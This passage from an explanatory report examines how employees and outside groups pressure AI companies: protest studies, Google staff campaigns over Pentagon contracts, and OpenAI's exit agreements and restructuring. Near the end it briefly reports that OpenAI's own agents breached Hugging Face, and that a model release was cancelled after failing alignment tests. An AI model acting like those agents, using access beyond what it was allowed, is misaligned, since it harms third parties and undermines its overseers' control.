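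The survey has no comparison group that missed the protests, and COP27, a UN climate summit, took place at the same time. Social Change Lab concedes that the summit may explain the overall rise in support. But it argues that the link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for the moderate group must have another cause, since awareness wasn't linked to support for climate policies, which the summit had probably increased. This argument helps, but someone who started following climate news that week could still have learned more about both groups and come to like the moderate one for other reasons. The questionnaire also asked about the two groups together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

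The survey also shows signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with lower support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified strongly with it. This pattern was no longer statistically significant when Social Change Lab looked at how each person changed between the surveys, so it may partly reflect who already paid attention to Just Stop Oil.

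Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) published the findings in *Nature Sustainability* as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a larger rise, from 50.4% to 53.7%, on a question about the goals of Friends of the Earth. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the result.

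Experiments avoid the problem of the overlapping summit by randomly assigning people to read about different protests. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments, which used invented newspaper articles about a larger and a smaller group with the same cause. In some versions both groups were peaceful, in some both were violent, and in others only the smaller group was violent. The British article described a university that had reduced its sustainable catering, and the American one described a campaign to ban fracking. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would join, donate to or otherwise support each group.

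| Support for | UK, 485 people | US, 455 people |
|---|---|---|
| A peaceful group beside another peaceful group | 3.36 | 3.56 |
| The same peaceful group beside a violent one | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| A violent group beside another violent group | 2.07 | 2.70 |
| The same violent group beside a peaceful one | 1.86 | 1.91 |

In Britain the moderates gained about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect, and the radicals' loss was not statistically significant. In the United States the radicals lost about as much as the British moderates gained, and the moderates' gain was significant among people who already sympathised with the cause but not overall. One possible reason for the difference is that the American article described the groups as having split over tactics, while the British one gave them no shared history. Dasch and colleagues found both effects in both countries after adjusting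 each group's rating for the other's, so the two results probably differ mainly in the size of the effects.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared people exposed to extreme tactics, such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure, with a control group. The tactics lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and more extreme tactics lowered it further. The study found no evidence that extreme tactics helped a more moderate group, which is evidence against assuming that such a benefit is normal.

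Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two further studies by Nylund and colleagues, one of 178 Australian students and one of 511 people in the UK. Extreme tactics put people off the activists who used them but didn't reduce support for the wider movement or for climate action.

Studies of real events also disagree. In the research that Dasch and colleagues review, conservatives living near a mix of peaceful and violent Black Lives Matter protests in 2020 were more likely to support the protesters' main policy goals. But earlier violent protests over racism moved some white voters towards the Republican party, environmental sabotage reduced the Green Party's vote nearby, and an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity.

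### From support to a concession

Even a reliable gain in support for a moderate group would not by itself win a concession. The group would have to turn that support into money, members or votes, and the decision-maker would have to care about these enough to change course. This process can stall at the start. In the M25 survey, awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth, but not for the kind of policies that Friends of the Earth wants.

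A few studies come closer to measuring how targets respond. Grandy and Hiatt cite earlier work on US oil and gas companies, which found that protests combined with congressional hearings made firms less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates. They also describe how Staples, the office supplies chain, chose to work with the Environmental Defense Fund after the Rainforest Action Network organised protests and a boycott against it. Among the studies of campaigns in Dasch's review, some found that a radical flank helped a campaign make progress, and one found no significant effect. A radical flank also made repression of both moderates and radicals more likely.

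The four main studies also differ in how many of the test's four combinations they cover.

| Study | Outcome | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and colleagues | Offers in a game | Small and large threats, always with a cooperative activist |
| Grandy and Hiatt | Time to a licence | Neither tactic, each alone, and both |
| Social Change Lab | Stated support | The same people before and after protests, with a moderate group throughout |
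| Dasch and colleagues | Intention to help a group | Peaceful and violent companions for the same group |

Only the hydropower study covers all four combinations, but activists, not researchers, chose which applications to protest. Dasch and colleagues always described two groups, so their experiments show the effect of replacing a peaceful second group with a violent one, not the effect of adding a second group to a movement that had only one.

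None of the four studies includes insiders who work for the target. PrivacyPlus is independent of both firms, and the hydropower objectors and Friends of the Earth are outside organisations. The groups in Dasch's British article were based at the university they criticised, but the article described them only as peaceful or violent protesters, and the researchers measured readers' support for the groups, not any decision by the university. In the hydropower data, the people closest to insiders are officials at other government agencies, who made most of the non-activist objections. Each non-activist objection was associated with a wait about 11% longer, but Grandy and Hiatt didn't examine whether protests made these objections more effective. The French study of LGBT workplace activists followed employees of the target, but it describes how activists divided the work and doesn't estimate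 how much each role contributed.

None of these studies is about AI, and none compares lobbying groups that combine inside and outside tactics with groups that use only one. The experiments on violent tactics may be a poor guide to the effects of a hunger strike outside an AI company's offices, because a hunger strike is much milder than the riots and arson in Dasch's American article. Social Change Lab cautions that a positive effect may be strongest in large movements, such as the climate movement, where people can easily tell moderates from radicals. More than 90% of its respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. AI campaign groups are probably much less well known, so a protest may not improve the public's opinion of a moderate group it has never heard of. Company executives are more likely to know who the moderates are, but none of these studies measured executives' opinions.

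## Google employees and military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Google's employees have campaigned against its military work since 2018. They won the first campaign and lost most of the later ones. The campaigns involved the same kind of insider and the same employer, but different amounts of outside help.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. Employees petitioned internally for Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. In April the New York Times reported that more than 3,000 people had signed (Fortune, 2018). According to Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018), nearly 4,000 had signed by mid-May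 and about a dozen employees were resigning, the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

The petitioners made a business argument as well as a moral one. Silicon UK's *Google Staff Quit Over Military Drone Project* quotes their warning that Maven would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent".

During the week of the resignations, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of researchers worried about autonomous weapons, published an open letter to Pichai and three other leaders of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, according to Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*. ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees* backed the demand to end the contract and asked Alphabet to commit never to develop military technology. More than 90 academics signed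 at the start, and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee, co-wrote the letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. The Register's *Boffins urge Google to drop military contract after employees resign* (2018) reported close to 300 signatories by 15 May.

Google's management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. On 7 June Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates international norms, but it said it would still work with the military. Project Maven continued without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became its best-known contractor. The employees had therefore changed Google's conduct much more than the Pentagon's.

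Among outside groups, the press made the clearest contribution. Gizmodo's report came before the petition, and later coverage turned an internal complaint into a public embarrassment. The academics wrote too late to have started the protest, since more than 3,100 employees had already signed the petition. They may have made the warning about talent more believable, because some of them teach the people Google wants to hire. One early signatory, in casilli.fr's *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its* (2018), credited "our joint action" for the principles, but as a signatory he had an obvious reason to think so.

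Maven is consistent with complementarity between employees and the press but doesn't establish it. The best alternative explanation is that thousands of signatures and a dozen resignations would have been enough without press coverage. Ruling that out would require comparing Maven with a similar Google contract from 2018 that staff opposed without publicity.

### From the pledge to its removal

The next campaign opposed Project Nimbus, a cloud and AI contract with Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google supplies AI tools under the contract to Israel's military and leading weapons makers. The group No Tech for Apartheid organised against the contract for three years and said that it had "yet to hear from a single executive". In April 2024 Google dismissed some employees who belonged to the campaign. The group called the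 firings illegal and promised to continue (Fortune, 2024), but Google kept the contract.

A month later about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter urging the company to drop its military contracts. Time magazine first reported the letter on 23 August, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*, so the signatories had no public support for three months. With Maven, the press reported the story before employees petitioned.

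On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passages on weapons and surveillance from its principles, ending a pledge that had lasted six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Keeping the pledge meant turning down contracts, so Google had a reason to drop it once the pressure faded. By then Google was rebuilding its defence business and competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government contracts, as Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* describes. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*.

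### Anthropic refuses

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed these companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's contract excluded lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Limiting use to what is lawful offers less protection than it seems to. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that, according to legal experts, US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance in practice.

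In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to drop its limits. On Thursday Anthropic indicated it would keep them. On Friday OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and in May it was still fighting the label in court.

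In this case, the resistance came from Anthropic's leadership. Employees at rival firms also spoke up, but too late to have caused the refusal. On the Thursday, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, urged colleagues in an internal channel to support Anthropic (*Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner, 2026). He and some friends then collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a similar deal. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a joint open letter (*Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, TechRadar).

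*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. Protect Democracy, an outside non-profit, organised the brief. The employees were using an outside channel to defend a competitor's policy, which makes sense because a refusal by Google would have made it less damaging for Anthropic to concede alone.

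The brief seems to have affected Google's negotiations with the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report of 18 March in which people close to the talks said that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the 2018 Maven protests. A former official added that the brief had deepened these concerns, since Google might back out again. The classic models don't include this kind of influence through the customer. The effect was limited, however, as Google signed about six weeks later.

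### Google signs

On 27 April more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. News broke almost immediately that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The contract says the technology "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google also cannot "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract.

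Turner had spent two months trying to prevent this. He wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a seven-seat review body, with two seats for Google's cloud division and a ten-day cap on delays. Hassabis told him to send it to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Managers kept assuring him that Google wouldn't sign such a deal.

He also looked for outside help. At a Paris conference in February, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the association he leads and to poll its members. By Turner's account, the association dropped the poll and never made a statement. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, also declined through his office. Turner suspects that fear of the Trump administration partly explains the silence. This is only his side of the story, but in it an insider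 asked outsiders for support when he thought it would matter and didn't get it.

OpenAI provides a comparison, since it had signed a similar deal two months earlier.

| | OpenAI, from February 2026 | Google, from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Internal dissent and at least one senior resignation | A letter with over 600 signatures, later about 1,000, and resignations |
| Outsiders | Customer boycotts of ChatGPT and heavy publicity | Much less public debate |
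| Company's response | Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and promised to renegotiate parts | A memo saying that Google "proudly" works with the military |
| Surveillance terms, as legal experts read them | Some contractual guarantee | No binding guarantee |

Google and OpenAI both faced protests from their own staff, but only OpenAI also faced strong pressure from customers, and only OpenAI made concessions. This contrast is the best evidence for complementarity in Google's case, but it has several weaknesses. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits just before signing, which made it easy to accuse of hypocrisy. It had also claimed from the first day that its contract protected those limits, so some of the difference in terms may predate the backlash. OpenAI published only a small part of its contract, and Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI warned that unpublished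 clauses could undermine the assurances. Finally, staff protested at both companies, so the comparison covers only half the test for complementarity and cannot show whether customer pressure would have worked without staff protests.

Timing also mattered. OpenAI signed on the day of Anthropic's deadline, when the dispute was already in the news. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that after the anger at OpenAI, Google's leaders hoped people had moved on. If people had, Google benefited from the fading attention without conceding anything.

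Most of the 2026 resignations came after the signing. A Google director left in June (Collins, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, 2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, stopped work the day after Google's announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. The BBC spoke to several others who had left or were planning to (Slashdot, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). In 2018, about a dozen people left before management decided, so their exits could influence the decision, whereas resignations after the 2026 signing could affect only later decisions.

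Some outcomes favored staff. Google also stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, and Turner, a harsh critic, takes this as a sign that the review sometimes works. A review can stop a project with an obvious military purpose, but under a contract that allows any lawful use, Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with the model.

### Where employees get their bargaining power

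In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025), Reis draws on earlier work by Haydn Belfield to argue that AI workers have succeeded because demand for their skills exceeds supply and they share a coherent culture. Few people can build frontier models, so these workers are expensive to lose, and their shared culture makes it easier for them to act together.

Dissenters at DeepMind could appeal to the company's culture. According to Turner, its founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the promise that its AI would never be used for military purposes, and in 2018 they signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. His message in February 2026 drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he wrote privately to the people who had reacted about the petition.

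Google has made this kind of organising harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven (not the Fortune reporter), says the company later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. In 2026 some employees hadn't heard of the letter to Pichai, or even of the deal, because Google never announced it internally.

Layoffs have also made employees more cautious. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (*The Future of Tech Labor*, 2025) interviewed 44 US tech workers and union staff who organise campaigns, across 28 workplaces. They describe mass layoffs, retaliation and outsourcing as obstacles to organising, and note that foreign workers' visas often depend on the employer they would be criticising. The researchers recruited organisers, mostly through their networks, so the study explains why organising is hard but doesn't measure how much harder it has become.

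The threat to leave has also weakened because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted terms similar to Google's, so an engineer who leaves over military work has few large AI companies to go to. Anthropic is the obvious exception. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, moved there from Google in 2026, but nothing public suggests that he left because of the Pentagon.

Some employees have turned to a union, which can keep pressing a demand after individual members leave. In May 2026, DeepMind's UK staff asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite after a vote that was 98% in favour (Stan, 2026). Theirs would be the first union at a frontier AI lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Its aims include ending the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff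 move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Such a union combines the inside and outside roles, since its members work at Google while its officials can campaign publicly without risking a Google job.

Employees may have lost in 2026 because refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for Google, rather than because they had become weaker. Google had just seen the Pentagon punish Anthropic, and Turner had warned his managers that the government could also use Google's antitrust problems against the company. Even the workforce of 2018 might have failed against those threats.

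The earlier defeats help separate the two explanations. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024 and removed the weapons pledge in 2025, before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, so by then employees had lost influence, or Google had come to value defence work more, or both. The Pentagon's threats can explain why Google accepted such permissive terms in April 2026, but not the whole decline.

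### If AI does more of the research

Turner based his campaign on the view that "talent is top-heavy". He thought Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but would have to listen if a few stars threatened to. Some invented figures show the logic. Suppose 100 engineers each have a 20% chance of leaving over a contract and replacing each one costs $1 million. The firm's expected loss is $20 million. If one leading scientist has the same chance of leaving and losing her would cost $500 million, the expected loss is $100 million. If turning down the contract costs $50 million, only the possible loss of the scientist outweighs that cost. If a government penalty raises the cost to $150 million, the combined expected loss of $120 million is too small to outweigh it.

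AI that does more of the research would reduce the cost of replacing an engineer. If that cost fell to $200,000, the 100 engineers would represent an expected loss of only $4 million. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Beatrice Nolan thinks automation is already shrinking headcounts and making internal resistance harder. Laura Nolan says companies want to move money into AI partly because they think it may replace engineers. Both describe what they see around them, and layoffs have other causes, so their remarks are weak evidence of how far automation has already reduced staff influence.

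The effect on leading scientists is less clear. As long as AI systems still need people to choose problems and judge results, the few who do this well may become more valuable, because each directs more work. Bargaining power would then be concentrated among fewer people before it disappeared. That would weaken petitions and strengthen private threats from senior people, for as long as those people were hard to replace.

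It would also make everything depend on whether a handful of people are willing to use their positions. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge and supported Anthropic in court. Turner asked him to use his influence to stop Google's deal and doesn't think he did. Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up, Discovery Loop, and took at least three prominent colleagues with him, as The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reported. No public information links his departure to the Pentagon contract. Google invested in the new company, which aims to automate machine learning research, and will supply its computing.

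Automation could also reduce what staff can reveal. Much of the outside pressure in this case began with something an employee knew, such as the existence of a petition or the terms of a deal. If fewer people work on a model, fewer can notice what the company is doing with it and tell a reporter. Employees would then have less to offer outsiders and less leverage over managers. A union or an embedded evaluator with a guaranteed right to information might partly make up for this, since neither depends on the company needing a large staff.

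## Former OpenAI employees and outside campaigners, 2024 to 2026

Many of OpenAI's best-known critics spoke up only after leaving, whereas most of Google's dissenters made their case while they still worked there. Someone who resigns is no longer an insider, because she loses access to the people who make decisions, but she keeps what she learned on the job. Journalists, lawyers and campaigners have used that knowledge in two linked disputes with OpenAI, first over the contracts it gave to departing staff and then over its plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business.

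### The exit agreements

OpenAI's employees often get most of their pay as equity, which vests (becomes theirs) in stages. They tend to think of vested equity as money already paid, according to a Vox story reposted by North County Cruisers. Until May 2024, OpenAI told people who left that they had to sign a release to keep their vested equity, according to NBC Los Angeles. The release included a promise never to disparage the company. People who signed couldn't acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

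Jacob Hilton, who left in 2023, signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement and later said he did so only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, gave up his equity to be free to criticise the company. Fortune (2024) reported both decisions.

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause, and that the company had been revising its exit paperwork for about a month. Vox then obtained hundreds of leaked documents. According to Gizmodo, Altman had reportedly signed some of the papers containing the equity provisions, and some departing employees had only a week to decide.

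Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the contract at a staff meeting on Wednesday, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, six days after the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former staff from it, except where the promise was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released "a majority" of them. A forum essay, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release.

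Insiders and outsiders seem to have needed each other here. Piper could not have challenged Altman's account without documents from somebody with access. According to the forum essay, many current staff didn't know about the terms, so they could not have organised against them. They learned about the terms from her story, and executives then had to face them in a meeting.

The best alternative explanation to complementarity is that OpenAI was already changing the paperwork, as Altman said, so future leavers would have escaped the clause anyway. But OpenAI could have fixed its forms quietly without releasing hundreds of people who had already signed. The month of changes that Altman described also began at about the time Kokotajlo left, so a departing employee may have prompted the revision.

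The concession was also unusually easy for OpenAI to make, and winning one like it takes very little pressure. OpenAI said it had never used the clause, so it gave up almost nothing by dropping it. Its rivals recruit the same people, so a reputation for threatening employees' equity would probably have hurt its hiring.

The exit terms also threatened every employee who held equity, whatever they thought about AI risk. When OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding his return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* links that revolt to equity that stood to be worth millions. This time the same equity was at risk from the exit terms, and Altman had to explain himself. Safety staff can't count on as many allies when they ask for a slower release.

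### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, current and former OpenAI workers published an open letter, which became known as the "Right to Warn" letter, asking AI companies to protect staff who raise safety concerns (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). Thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously, and Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who used to work at Google, endorsed it. According to The Verge, the signatories wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses, set up a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let staff take concerns to the public, and not retaliate against those who did.

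OpenAI had mostly accepted the non-disparagement demand twelve days earlier. The other demands were harder to accept because they would commit a company to protecting criticism of products it had not yet built.

The letter's signatories had no power to enforce any of this, but in July other OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). Senator Charles Grassley then wrote to OpenAI, citing a Washington Post report that the company had rushed safety testing of GPT-4 Omni to meet a launch date, despite employees' concerns (Press Herald, 2024).

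Other members of Congress used what insiders had revealed. A letter published by Senator Schatz's office noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have non-retaliation policies and asked whether the company followed the same rule. Two Democrats, Warren and Trahan, cited the secret testing of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft denied the tests until a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

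These letters show that information moved from employees to the press and then to legislators, but not that OpenAI changed its safety testing as a result. Although a senator's letter can embarrass a company, the company can usually answer it in general terms.

Whistleblower laws could strengthen this link by reducing the money employees risk when they speak. Suppose an engineer knows that her company skipped a promised test and would accept an expected loss of up to $300,000 to report it. If reporting carries a 50% risk of losing $2 million in shares, her expected loss is $1 million, and she stays silent. A law that cut the risk to 10% would reduce her expected loss to $200,000, and she would report. Outsiders would then learn about the broken promise without waiting for someone as willing as Kokotajlo to give up a fortune.

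US securities law already forbids companies from stopping staff who want to report suspected violations to the SEC, but a company can develop a dangerous model without violating securities law. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would bar retaliation against people who report AI security flaws or legal violations to federal officials, Congress or their managers, and would stop employers from making staff waive that right. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, also protects some employees of frontier developers. Neither is designed to protect someone who gives documents to a reporter, which is how the exit agreements became public.

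### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, which the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced that it would turn this arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to NBC San Diego, the nonprofit would have received shares and become a separate organisation with no control over the company, and investors' notes would have turned into equity.

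Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival, xAI, had already sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. On 11 April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in his case through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor. According to The Decoder, they said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control to recruit people worried about AI safety, and that some recruits had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Outsiders could not easily have known what OpenAI's recruiters had promised, though its charter was public.

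In a declaration attached to the brief, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about his involvement in the exit agreements (Fortune, 2025). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief because its factual claims didn't help her with the legal questions she was deciding. She had accepted briefs from Encode, an advocacy group, and from Delaware's attorney general earlier in the case, when the issue was whether to block the restructuring immediately. Inside knowledge was therefore of little use in court at this later stage, however relevant it was to the wider dispute.

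According to Fortune, some former employees joined Hinton, Stuart Russell, Lessig and others in an open letter less than two weeks after the brief. The letter, published on the website Not For Private Gain and sent to OpenAI's nonprofit board, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the conversion. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and the attorneys general oversee charities in those states, so they could act on the complaint.

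On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general. On 28 October the attorneys general allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead on agreed terms.

| | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | Passes to shareholders | Stays with the nonprofit, which appoints the directors |
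| Nonprofit's stake | Shares, at a value to be set by advisers | About 26% |
| Cap on investors' returns | Ends | Ends |
| Safety decisions | No special rule | Directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release |
| Attorneys general | No continuing role specified | Advance notice of major governance changes |

The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The nonprofit kept formal control of the company, but the limit on profits disappeared. The nonprofit's board and the company's board also had almost the same members at first, so the nonprofit's independence depended on people who served on both.

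Delaware's attorney general had filed her own brief in Musk's case before the twelve former employees filed theirs, so they didn't alert her to the problem. She and California's attorney general also had the legal power to act without them. The two offices might have insisted on nonprofit control anyway, since protecting charitable assets is part of their job.

The safety terms are harder to explain as routine charity law, which tends to focus on whether a charity gets a fair price. They match the former staff's concerns, but OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, so a diligent official could have sought safety terms without their help. Neither office has said publicly which arguments persuaded it. The evidence supports only the claim that the former employees may have made the officials firmer.

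Outside groups continued to build on insiders' accounts after May. In June 2025 two watchdog groups published "The OpenAI Files", which combined those accounts with legal documents and press reports to question the company's leadership and safety culture (Nolan, 2025). Outsiders faced risks too. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law, publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025). A group that small can lose a lot of working time to a legal dispute with OpenAI.

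### Musk loses on time

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in spring 2026. On 18 May, the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Michigan Public, 2026). He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that this period had begun long before he sued, since his donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or not apparent to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023, according to Daily Journal.

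The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026). He asked the court for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately. When he answered OpenAI's counterclaims on 10 August, the court had not granted that request and he had not formally appealed, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language legal analysis, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. The remaining claims, mostly about competition, were continuing alongside court-ordered mediation.

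Musk, an outsider with a great deal of money and a legal claim, won nothing on the nonprofit question. The attorneys general negotiated before the restructuring was complete and won binding terms. Officials with authority over a pending decision seem to have been more useful to the former employees' cause than a lawsuit about past conduct. Musk's rivalry with OpenAI may also have hurt him, because it let the company portray the suit as an attempt to slow a competitor.

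### What each departure costs

Every public resignation also removes an advocate from inside the company. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, two of whom the company had reportedly fired over alleged leaks. Among the eight were Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than humans. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power, but dissolved the team within days of their leaving. Of the ten people who had contributed to a December 2023 post announcing grants for the team's field, not counting administrative and communications staff, only three were still at the company.

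Leike said that he had been losing arguments over priorities for some time and that his team was "struggling for compute", so the departures may not be what ended the team. An insider whom managers already ignore gives up little influence by leaving, but someone who still wins some arguments gives up more. Outsiders rarely know which kind of insider has resigned.

Departures also change the makeup of the remaining staff. Transformer noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike appeared not to have signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. All four had left by mid-May 2024. Those who stayed were presumably more loyal to Altman on average, which would make the next internal protest harder to organise.

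An employee who leaves and campaigns moves from the inside role to the outside one. If nobody sympathetic stays behind, the movement loses any benefit of combining the two. During the exit agreements dispute, enough employees stayed at OpenAI to question executives in person. The public campaign over the restructuring relied mainly on people who had already left.

Some of what former employees know also goes out of date faster than the rest. A contract or a recruiter's promise from 2019 was still good evidence in 2025, but knowledge of how a company tests its models may be obsolete after a few releases. Someone who leaves over testing therefore has little time to use what they know.

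### The departures of autumn 2026

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too risky to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in the Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing problems afterwards was no longer safe and that AI needed safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation, according to The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*.

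Robinson joined what he called a "parade of former colleagues" and admitted that his own resignation was "something of a cliché". Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* also mentions the earlier exit of OpenAI's safety chief, Johannes Heidecke. Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic in September with a public warning about the pace of AI development.

Before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in late September. It had also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after the model did badly on internal alignment tests, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI's reply to Robinson listed work it said was under way, such as better monitoring and more use of outside evaluators. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and later incidents like it, explain these steps better than any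 resignation does.

Robinson also gave outsiders little new information to act on. His essay offered an expert's judgement, which may influence readers, but nothing like the signed exit documents. He said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

Older internal warnings gave critics more evidence. Months before the breach, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, The Straits Times, 2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* later described other warnings that staff thought managers had neglected. The two employees' emails achieved nothing at the time, but they recorded what executives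 knew before the breach, and lawmakers could use that once the press had reported it.

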